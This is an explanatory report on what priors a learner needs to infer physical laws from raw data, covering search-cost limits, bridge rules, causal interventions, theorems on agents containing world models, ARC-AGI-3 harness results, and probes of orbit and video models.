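Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes infinite computing power, enough to simulate every possible universe with simple physics. A physical superintelligence would have to find its hypotheses with a finite computer. Before it could find any law of gravity, it would have to explain the picture as a view of a three-dimensional scene, and one critic estimated how hard that step would be. A ray tracer is a program that does this by following a line from the camera into the scene to work out what each pixel shows.

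The critic took 64 bytes, or 512 bits, as the size of a very compact ray tracer. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, programs of that length. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, they would test about 3 × 10¹⁰⁷ programs. That is enough to cover every program of 44.6 bytes, but too few to cover every 64-byte program by a factor of about 4 × 10⁴⁶. If the search used only the atoms of the Milky Way, ran for a hundred years, and needed a million atoms for one second to test each program, it would cover programs of about 30 bytes.

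An independent calculation gives a similar answer. *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (Omohundro, 2014) uses the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the visible universe can have performed at most 10¹²² operations since the big bang. This is roughly 2⁴⁰⁶, so even at one operation per program, the search could not get past programs of about 51 bytes. Omohundro also applies the limit to quantum computers, which seems too strong. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the number of trials a classical search needs, or 2²⁵⁶ for 512 bits, although each trial would still have to run a whole program.

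The figure of 64 bytes is uncertain. *City In A Bottle* (Willison, 2024) links to a programmer's explanation of a related program that draws an animated city in 256 bytes. That program is four times as long, so an exhaustive search for it would take 2¹⁵³⁶ times as many trials. Such tiny programs also rely on a language and a display system that other people built, and a learner starting from a bare machine would have to find those too. A ray tracer that could reproduce a real photograph would need more code and a detailed description of the scene.

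However, nobody on the other side proposed trying every program. One defender suggested that a learner that had already arranged the pixels in a grid could list perhaps a million ideas about what the grid might represent, such as a slice through a solid or the view along lines spreading from a point. It could then fit a model of each kind to the picture. The defender pointed out that a basic ray tracer needs only geometry and algebra, and that someone had written one in 35 lines of JavaScript.

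As with unknown file formats, searching in stages saves a great deal of work if each stage gives some feedback. Suppose the 64-byte program consisted of eight 8-byte pieces, and the learner could recognise each correct piece because it improved the fit. The learner would need at most 8 × 2⁶⁴, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰, trials. A million computers, each testing a billion pieces a second, would finish in under two days.

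The search-cost estimate therefore rules out blind search but not a superintelligence that searches well. Searching well requires good guesses about which ideas to try first and which partial successes to pursue. The critic explained that people invented ray tracers with so little search because they already had physics, and far more evidence than one picture. The defender expected three-dimensional scenes to appear among the first million ideas, but admitted having no special insight into whether the universal prior would place them there.

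## What must a learner assume about the environment beyond its data?

A theory of gravity alone cannot predict pixels. To predict a frame of video from Einstein's equations, a hypothesis must add a planet, an apple and a camera, and specify where the camera points and how it turns light into numbers. The bridge rule is the part of the hypothesis that specifies how the world it describes produces the learner's data.

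### The price of a bridge

The universal prior counts total length, so a bit spent on the bridge costs as much as a bit spent on a law. Critics of Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple noticed that this can favour a strange world. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Physical world | World of coloured cells |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 2,000 bits | 6,000 bits |
| Scene and bridge rule | 20,000 bits | 100 bits |
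| Total | 22,000 bits | 6,100 bits |

The second world contains only a grid of coloured cells, and a long list of odd rules makes a red patch slide down it. The bridge rule is just "read the cells row by row". The laws are three times as long as the physical ones, yet this world starts with odds of 2¹⁵⁹⁰⁰ to 1 in its favour.

More data can reverse the odds, because the learner has to specify the laws and the bridge only once. If the physical account also predicts the shadows and the turning of the apple, it might save 300 bits more per frame than its rival. It would then make up its 15,900-bit disadvantage after 53 frames. Three frames would make up only 900 bits.

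Lowering the complexity penalty on bridge rules soon creates a new problem. If bridge rules carried no penalty, the hypothesis with the lowest total penalty would be an empty world with a bridge rule that contains the whole file.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that bridge rules are probably short. The defender guessed that the known laws of physics plus a megabyte of bridge rules and local facts would be enough, and that a gigabyte of video would plausibly reveal them. The guess is reasonable for that much video but looks optimistic for a few frames, because the extra megabyte would have to shorten the description of the data by more than a megabyte compared with simpler accounts. In the contest over the crystal photograph, the main solver saved only about 48 kilobytes by knowing the file's structure, although nobody tried a physical model.

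The learner must also allow for bridges that change. If someone scratches the camera lens, a learner certain of its bridge rule will conclude that the world contains a thin line that moves wherever the camera points. Agents like AIXI have a more extreme version of this problem, because in all their hypotheses the environment affects them only by sending observations. Such an agent can predict that its input will turn to zeros, but it has no hypothesis in which a falling anvil destroys it and the input stops. Some theorists call these agents Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter.

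### The apple was a computer graphic

In the reply to Yudkowsky, titotal discloses that the example picture of the apple came from a computer-generated video and the one of the grass came from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Neither program's code included Newtonian gravity or general relativity, so a learner that deduced either theory from these pictures would have done so from pixels that did not depend on it.

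The disclosure shows that the same frames fit a world with no such physics. It does not quite show that the learner's conclusion would be false, because the computers that drew the apple were in a world where general relativity holds. Somebody may have filmed an apple in a physical world, somebody in a physical world may have drawn one, or the drawing program may be all that exists. The second hypothesis was true of titotal's pictures. A preference for short descriptions favours the third, which needs no planet, artist or theory of gravity.

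titotal argues that the possibility of simulation makes Ockham's razor cut even harder, since anyone simulating a falling apple would put in only the simplest laws that do the job. A reader of the essay pointed out that the learner might be watching a hand-made animation that follows no physical laws at all.

To rule all this out in advance, a learner would need a prior that gives weight only to worlds in which light from real objects reached a real lens. That prior would have been wrong about titotal's pictures, and no evidence could have corrected it. A softer prior might put the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real camera. If a rendering program reproduces the frames exactly as well as the physical account does, seeing them will leave those odds unchanged. The learner's confidence that the apple was real would then come entirely from its prior. Sensor noise and coloured fringes in the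 frames would be evidence against a crude renderer, which leaves them out, but a careful animator can add both.

### Which way does the cause run?

Suppose the learner assumes the apples are real and looks for a force between two of them. titotal notes that apples placed side by side may change the flow of air so that it pushes them together. Every video of a pair of apples would include this push along with any gravitational pull, so averaging over more videos would not separate the two. Cavendish separated them by putting his apparatus in an enclosure that kept out the wind, but a learner that can only watch cannot intervene in this way.

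The difference matters even in a file with two columns of 0s and 1s. Say that one column records whether a heater is on and the other whether a window is open, for 100 separate hours:

| | Window open | Window shut |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 30 | 10 |
| Heater off | 20 | 40 |

Perhaps the heater makes the room stuffy, so people open the window. Under this explanation, the heater is on 40% of the time, and people open the window in 75% of the hours when it is on and a third of the hours when it is off. The probability that the heater is on and the window is open is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, as in the table.

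Alternatively, an open window may cool the room, causing a thermostat to switch on the heater. In this account, the window is open 50% of the time, and the heater comes on in 60% of those hours and 20% of the others. The probability that the window is open and the heater is on is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as in the first account, and the other three cells also match. The likelihood ratio between the two accounts is therefore 1, and adding more rows would not change it.

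The accounts disagree as soon as someone touches the equipment:

| Intervention | Heater causes window | Window causes heater |
|---|---|---|
| Force the heater on | Window open 75% of the time | Window open 50% of the time |
| Force the window open | Heater on 40% of the time | Heater on 60% of the time |

This table follows from the way interventions work in a causal model. The model represents the joint probability as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. An intervention deletes the factor for the variable being set and leaves the others unchanged. If the heater affects the window, the window is still open 75% of the time when the heater is forced on. If the window affects the heater, forcing the heater on removes the only link between them, so the window is open half the time. If the first account is true, fifty forced trials would supply on average about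 9 bits of evidence for it, or odds of roughly 700 to 1.

A learner that cannot intervene can still get a causal direction from its prior. It might assume that causes come before effects, which helps if the data include the exact minute of each change. Preferring the shorter description helps less. The account with a thermostat may be a little shorter because its numbers are slightly rounder, but that is a poor reason to conclude that a thermostat exists.

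Programmers who decode a file format by feeding known inputs to the software are intervening in the same way. In a collection of photographs, one byte of the header might be high whenever the picture is bright. The byte could store the brightness or the hour, since people take most of their bright pictures around midday. More photographs of the same kind may not show which. A programmer who has the camera's software can save the same picture at noon and again at midnight, and if the byte changes, it depends on the clock.

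### What a robust agent must know

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines whether an agent can cope with changes in its world without knowing the causes at work. The agent is told what has changed and makes one decision without retraining. The changes are interventions on individual variables, such as forcing a heater on, and random mixtures of these interventions. If the agent decides optimally under all of them, its decisions are enough to recover the full causal diagram, including every probability in it, for all the variables that affect its payoff.

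The proof uses the points where the best decision changes. Suppose the agent wins a prize for guessing correctly whether the window is open. An experimenter forces the heater on with probability q and otherwise forces the window shut. If the heater causes the window to open, the window is open with probability 0.75 × q, so the agent should switch its guess from "shut" to "open" when q passes two thirds. If the window causes the heater to turn on, the probability is 0.5 × q, which never exceeds one half, so the agent has no reason to switch. An observer who sees only the guesses can therefore recover both the direction of causation and the 75% figure.

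The theorem allows for agents that make mistakes. When an agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, its decisions still determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. The model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions for any payoff that depends on the same variables.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and its best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones where a variable matters but never changes the expected payoff. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as guesses and diagnoses. Richens and Everitt expected that they could lift this last restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on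 Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so.

The two columns do not fix the direction of cause, so no method of training on them alone can guarantee an agent that copes with both kinds of forcing. The direction would have to come from somewhere else. "Learn" in the paper's title is a little too narrow, because the proof shows that the agent's decisions contain the causal model, and a designer could have built that model in from the start.

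### What an agent with many goals must know

A second theorem varies the agent's goal instead of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. They assumed that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. They also assumed that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

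Anyone who can query this agent can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time, the formula gives these limits:

| Failure rate δ | Subgoals n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 0.075 |
| 10% | 10,001 | 0.0075 |
| 90% | 101 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 10,001 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that fails most of the time must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. With the figures in the first row, the permitted error for a transition that happens once in a thousand times is almost five times the transition's probability.

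The method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues. For example, suppose the agent can commit to a machine jamming either at most 30 times in 100 presses or more than 30 times. A competent agent commits to the more likely option. Raising the threshold to 31, 32 and so on until the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of how often the machine jams.

Richens and colleagues also proved that this fails for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent's choices can be optimal and still give no information about the transition probabilities. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

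Under this theorem, an agent needs less causal knowledge than under the earlier one. If the heater and the window change within the same time step, an agent can know exactly how likely each combination of their states is to follow each action and still not know which one affects the other. It could reach all its goals in this room and then make mistakes when someone replaces the thermostat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

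Full observation is a large assumption for a learner that starts from raw data. An agent that sees the true state has no bridge problem, because someone has already divided its world into states and labelled them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem, as its title indicates, to agents that see only part of the state. But all of these results concern what a competent agent must contain, not how a learner with no experience could become competent.

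### Games without instructions

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that any test of intelligence involves prior knowledge, so he listed the priors that his own puzzles assume. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) applies this idea to interactive games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. It has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of selecting a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

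The designers allow themselves four kinds of prior, based on what psychologists call core knowledge:

- objects persist, move, collide and can hide one another
- shapes have symmetries, insides, outsides and holes
- things may fall, keep moving or bounce
- some objects pursue goals

The designers exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". But the player receives the grid already decoded, and the instructions to AI models begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player therefore knows the encoding and knows that a goal exists, but doesn't know how each small world is arranged. It can also intervene, although the designers stop an AI model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median person needed. The undo button lets it test an action and take it back, which AIXI could not do in Leike and Hutter's hell.

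Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. This is what the designers mean when they say that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level, the designers take the median number of actions among the people who finished it, divide it by the AI's count, and square the result, with a cap for unusually fast play. If the median is 10 actions and the AI needed 40, the AI gets about 6% for that level. Later levels count for more. At the release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Slow solutions score very little, so it may have finished more than one level in 200.

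### Why the harness matters

A model plays the ARC-AGI-3 games through a harness, the software that shows it each frame, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

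In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's newest model under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are the scores on the games that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models:

| Model | Harness | Score |
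|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official, at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol's.

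Astra played the same games with the same training under both harnesses, so missing priors about objects or goals cannot explain the 37-point gap. The gap comes mostly from how much the model could keep of what it had discovered. A Bayesian learner's posterior after one move is its prior for the next, and a harness that discards part of it makes the learner work out the same things again. At low reasoning effort, the gap was wider, with 17.5% against 98.0%. The Provider Adapter result is the better guide to whether a model's assumptions are good enough to infer the rules of a new game, since human players also kept their memories between moves. The Standard result also tests how well a model takes notes. The low scores in March were therefore weaker evidence about the models' priors than they seemed.

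Astra also appears to build the kind of model that Richens and colleagues describe. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its notes record objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs that simulated a maze game's walls, fights and moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what it saw.

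None of this shows that the four kinds of prior are enough. The designers limited the knowledge that the games require, but Astra had learned from a vast amount of human writing before its first move. Models may also know the puzzle format. During an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly named the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals. The designers also made sure that people could solve every game, but a learner in an unknown world can't assume that its problems are solvable.

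## Do neural networks trained on motion learn the laws behind it?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach enough different goals must contain a model of its world. Most neural networks are trained on the easier task of predicting what comes next, and they can predict well without learning the right law. In 1609 Johannes Kepler published his finding that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers forecast their positions very well. Nearly eighty years later, Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also gave quantities that Kepler's rules could not, such as how hard the Sun pulls on each planet.

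In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to forecast orbits and then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. In their test, the inductive bias probe, they give a trained network many small new tasks and examine how it generalises. Many generalisations fit a small dataset, which is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem, so the ones a network makes reveal its bias.

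### Respecting and distinguishing states

The probe needs a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. Suppose someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at the first, and the input is the list of moves. The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so the world model assigns them the same state.

The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled walks. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of new examples.) They then record its answers for other walks, and repeat the procedure with 100 different labellings. A network whose bias matches the world model should give the two walks above the same answer every time, whatever that answer is. If φ(x) is the state of input x, and m is the function the network learns from one dataset, the two scores are

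R-IB = the probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − the probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB measures whether the network makes the same predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states. The probe needs both, because a network that outputs 0 for every input has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. Two different positions get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB of about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

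Planets have continuous states, made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so two orbits almost never share exactly the same state. The researchers therefore measure how closely the network's answers for one input match its answers for another across all the datasets, and compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

### The orbit experiment

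The training data consisted of 10 million simulated sequences, each tracking a solar system with one to ten planets. Half of the sequences recorded positions every week and the other half every six months. Together they contained 20 billion tokens (the separate symbols that the network takes as input). The network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers.

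The model accurately predicted positions in solar systems outside the training set, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The probe gave a very different result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

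They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest badly. On a larger set of 10,000 systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit some numbers, to find what law the predicted forces followed. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
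|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ ÷ r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The oracle used the known forces for the two most similar states, and symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law all five times. The examples were therefore enough for a learner that had the state.

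Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The five formulas alone are weak evidence for that, because a single set of poor predictions could produce them all. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it never exceeds 0.001 in the simulation. The second formula is then constant to within one part in 100,000, so the regression seems to have found no law there.

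The comparison with the oracle is also slightly unfair, because the oracle received the planet's mass directly. Newton's formula requires that mass, but positions alone hardly reveal it, since a planet much lighter than its star moves in nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. The researchers largely dealt with this by including two known forces from every test orbit in the training examples. The masses stay fixed within an orbit, so a learner that had the inverse-square rule could calculate the other forces from either one. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses do affect the motion. This time the regression gave m₁ ÷ eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

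### Language models on the same problem

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not mention that the numbers to predict were forces.

Predicting the force in the paper's sample prompt is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. With the sun at the origin, the force is 2.9077 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.9093 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each force by the squared distance gives 0.02118 and 0.02119, which agree to within the rounding of the coordinates. Many rules would fit two points so close together, but ten points spread along the orbit can distinguish the inverse-square rule from the others. At the last point, (−20.28,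 −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the force should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' predictions across five solar systems were poor. The formulas that fitted these predictions were simpler than those that fitted the orbit network's, although Vafa and colleagues caution that the smaller test may explain the difference.

### Does the probe test knowledge or fine-tuning?

One objection is that a network might contain the right law and still fail the probe. Fine-tuning changes the network, and a hundred examples may be too few to connect a new output to something it already computes. The language models provide some support for this objection, because all three failed even though they can state Newton's law when asked.

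Results from the board game Othello lend it more. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from 20 million games, and the networks' top predictions were almost always legal moves. The state here is the board. These are the transformer's scores, along with those for the walks on five positions:

| Task | Earlier training | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | None | 0.27 | 0.74 |
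| Walks | Predicting moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | None | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Predicting moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

By these scores, training on Othello games did not make the transformer better at respecting boards and made it worse at distinguishing them. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to report which colour had more tiles, the one trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The games had taught the transformer something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Better probe scores did go with better results on such questions across architectures, but the comparison covered only five.

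The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, so they don't measure the network alone. When the researchers raised the number of labelled Othello examples from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

Even so, the probe does detect some effects of earlier training. On the walks, learning to predict moves raised R-IB in all five architectures. In Othello, the probe also helped to show that the networks had mostly learned which next moves a board allowed, rather than the full board. They tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves, which were all they had needed for their original task.

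How much the objection matters depends on the claim. In this report, a world model has to be usable for new questions, and the orbit network could not use whatever it had learned to answer a question about force. But a low score does not show that nothing inside the network corresponds to force. Researchers have to examine the network's internal values to find that out.

### From ellipses to forces

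In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to examine the orbit network that Vafa's group released. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers reproduces some quantity, such as a planet's position.

They traced part of the failure to the encoding. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. Every symbol starts with its own random list of numbers, so at first bin 3,500 is no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Even after training, the best weighted sum of these numbers recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

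Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map cannot work out distances, or therefore gravity. This is plausible but not certain, because the network forecast positions accurately despite the poor map. It may also store them in a form that a weighted sum of the symbols' numbers does not capture.

Experiments with a simple wave showed how the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

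1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. The improvement slowed with very large datasets.

The researchers then dropped the bins and gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up, because each forecast becomes part of the input for the next, and some planets were forecast to fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred them.

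These two changes improved the network's forecasts but did not yet produce Newton's account. To get that, Liu and colleagues shortened the context, the number of past positions the network can use, from 100 to 2. In Newtonian mechanics the next position depends on the current position, the velocity and the force. The falling apple's last two positions were 112 and 130 pixels, so at constant speed it would next be at 130 + 18 = 148. Gravity adds 6, which gives 154. A network that receives only two positions has to work out the 6 from where the object is.

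Linear probes recovered different quantities from the two kinds of network:

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in long forecasts | Higher | Lower |

With a long context, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler would have done, but with a short context it calculates something very close to the force. Intermediate context lengths give intermediate results.

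### How much physics did the changes contain?

Using ordinary numbers for coordinates assumes that space is continuous and that nearby positions are alike. A physicist would consider this a mild assumption, but a learner given a raw file would first have to discover which bits are coordinates. Training with noise assumes that a small error in the data about the past should change the forecast only slightly. That assumption suits a single planet, but it would be false for a chaotic system over long periods.

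Limiting the context to two positions is a much stronger assumption. It rules out any influence from the more distant past and leaves exactly what a second-order law needs, which is a large part of Newton's framework. Liu and colleagues chose two because they already knew the form of the law. A learner that chose its context length by the accuracy of long forecasts would have picked the longer one and kept using ellipses.

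Their simulation also helped because every planet orbited a sun with the same gravitational strength, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' data ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, but measuring how strongly its star pulls takes a third. Because that strength never varied in their simulation, the network could learn it during training, so it learned an origin fact along with the law, like the 4.9 in the formula for falling objects near the Earth.

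None of the three changes contains the inverse-square rule, so the network learned it from the data. But a linear probe shows only that a quantity can be read from the network's internal values. The researchers had to know to look for force, and they did not test whether the short-context network could use it for a new task, as the inductive bias probe would.

### Learning from video

The orbit networks received coordinates. A network that learns from video has to find the objects in the pixels as well. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a network that fills in hidden parts of ordinary videos. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated shapes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without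 Physics Loss?*, took six existing generators and adapted them to videos of hanging objects that an earthquake shakes. The three groups asked different things of their networks:

| | V-JEPA | Generators for simulated shapes | Generators for hanging objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | None | None, except for the part that compresses images | Extensive training on other video |
| Training videos | Everyday activities and tutorials | 30,000 to 3 million clips of moving balls | 5,206 clips of swinging lamps |
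| Input in the test | A short clip | The first three frames | One frame or two seconds of video, the ceiling's motion and two lengths |
| Measure | Surprise at impossible events | Error in the balls' speed | Agreement with the equation of a pendulum |

V-JEPA predicts a summary of the hidden part of a video rather than its pixels. It learns the form of this summary during training. The distance between the predicted and actual summaries serves as a measure of surprise. Psychologists test infants in a similar way, by showing them a possible and an impossible event and timing how long they look at each.

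With no training on the task, V-JEPA identified which of two videos was impossible 98% of the time on one set of tests, 66% on another and 62% on a third, where guessing would give 50%. A network that predicts pixels scored close to chance, as did two multimodal language models of the time, although the language models had to answer a question in words. V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects, for example that a ball still exists when a screen hides it. A version of V-JEPA did not clearly beat untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

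Garrido and colleagues also trained versions of the network on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated about 2,000 times, and these still scored above 70% on every property in one of the test sets. They argue from such results that a learner does not need built-in core knowledge of objects, the kind of prior that the ARC-AGI-3 designers assume. The results show that nobody has to program in the concept of an object, at least for these tests. But the choice of video mattered greatly, and a network trained only on clips of small hand movements scored almost at chance. Detecting that a ball has vanished unexpectedly also requires much less knowledge than a law of motion.

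### Outside the training range

Kang and colleagues set a stricter test with a simpler law, that a ball keeps a constant speed when nothing pushes it. Three frames are enough to measure that speed. Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos, their large generator had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized generator had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

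The mistakes suggest that the generators were copying similar training examples. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a generator sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match. In another experiment, a generator trained only on videos of red balls and blue squares matched examples by colour before shape. In all 1,400 test trials, it turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls.

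The generators did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues made each scene from four of eight kinds of object and kept ten combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically implausible when the generators had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when they had trained on 60 combinations and ten times as many videos. The generators also did well on speeds missing from the training data if the gap in the training range was small.

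A network can depend less on its training examples if its designers build more structure into it. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a simulator that represents a scene as particles in three-dimensional space, called 3D Gaussians, rather than as flat images. When the researchers removed the ground, a case absent from its training data, the simulated motion remained physically consistent, but a fine-tuned version of Cosmos, a general video generator, often left the objects hanging in the air.

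### Pendulums in an earthquake

Li and colleagues tested for a small effect that is hard to fake. A pendulum that swings further takes longer over each swing. For a largest angle of θ, in radians, the period is approximately

T ≈ T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the period of very small swings. The exact formula makes a swing of 60° last 7.1% longer than one of 10°, whereas the simplified equation for small swings gives both the same period. The effect was scarce in the training videos. It accounted for 0.74% of the squared motion, and only 1% of the two-second windows included swings beyond 45°. The training rewarded the generators for matching the videos and never mentioned an equation.

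Given two seconds of a real swing, five of the six generators reproduced the longer period. Most of the effect remained when the researchers substituted a swing that followed the simplified equation, so the generators were not merely copying the rhythm of those two seconds. Given a single frame, only Wan reproduced the longer period, and only in three of four repeated runs. Hunyuan left the object motionless in mid-air when given a single frame of it at 60°, but made it swing properly when given two seconds of video.

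If Li and colleagues had tested Hunyuan only with single frames, they might have concluded that it had learned nothing about pendulums. A single frame shows an object's position but not its speed, so the generator has to assume a speed before it can apply any law. This supports the objection to the inductive bias probe, since a network can fail a test even if it has learned the law. It also suggests testing separately whether a network has learned the law and whether it estimates the starting state correctly.

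The generators also went beyond their training examples. The lamps in training had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test included 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Wan's swings matched the new lengths with a typical error of at most 6.3%. Copying the closest training example would have given a larger error, because the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. Wan inferred the length from the picture, and its swings hardly changed when the researchers supplied a false length. Brief events were harder to reproduce. When a block rocked and struck the floor, a version of Wan showed only 31% of the true loss of speed at each impact.

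These results look better than Kang and colleagues' partly because the tests stayed closer to the training range. Pretraining seems to matter too. Li and colleagues trained two networks on the lamp videos alone. On ordinary test cases, these networks' errors were about half of Wan's, and given two seconds of video they also reproduced the longer period. But their swings matched lengths outside the training range in at most 18 of 36 trials, while Wan's matched in all 36. When a picture contained three hanging objects, the networks merged them into one.

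Thus, the networks that fitted the lamp videos best generalised worst. Wan's advantage came from its earlier training on other videos, which almost certainly included many swinging objects, so its success shows how much a prior learned from this world can help a learner in the same world.

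## Can a learner get useful priors from invented worlds?

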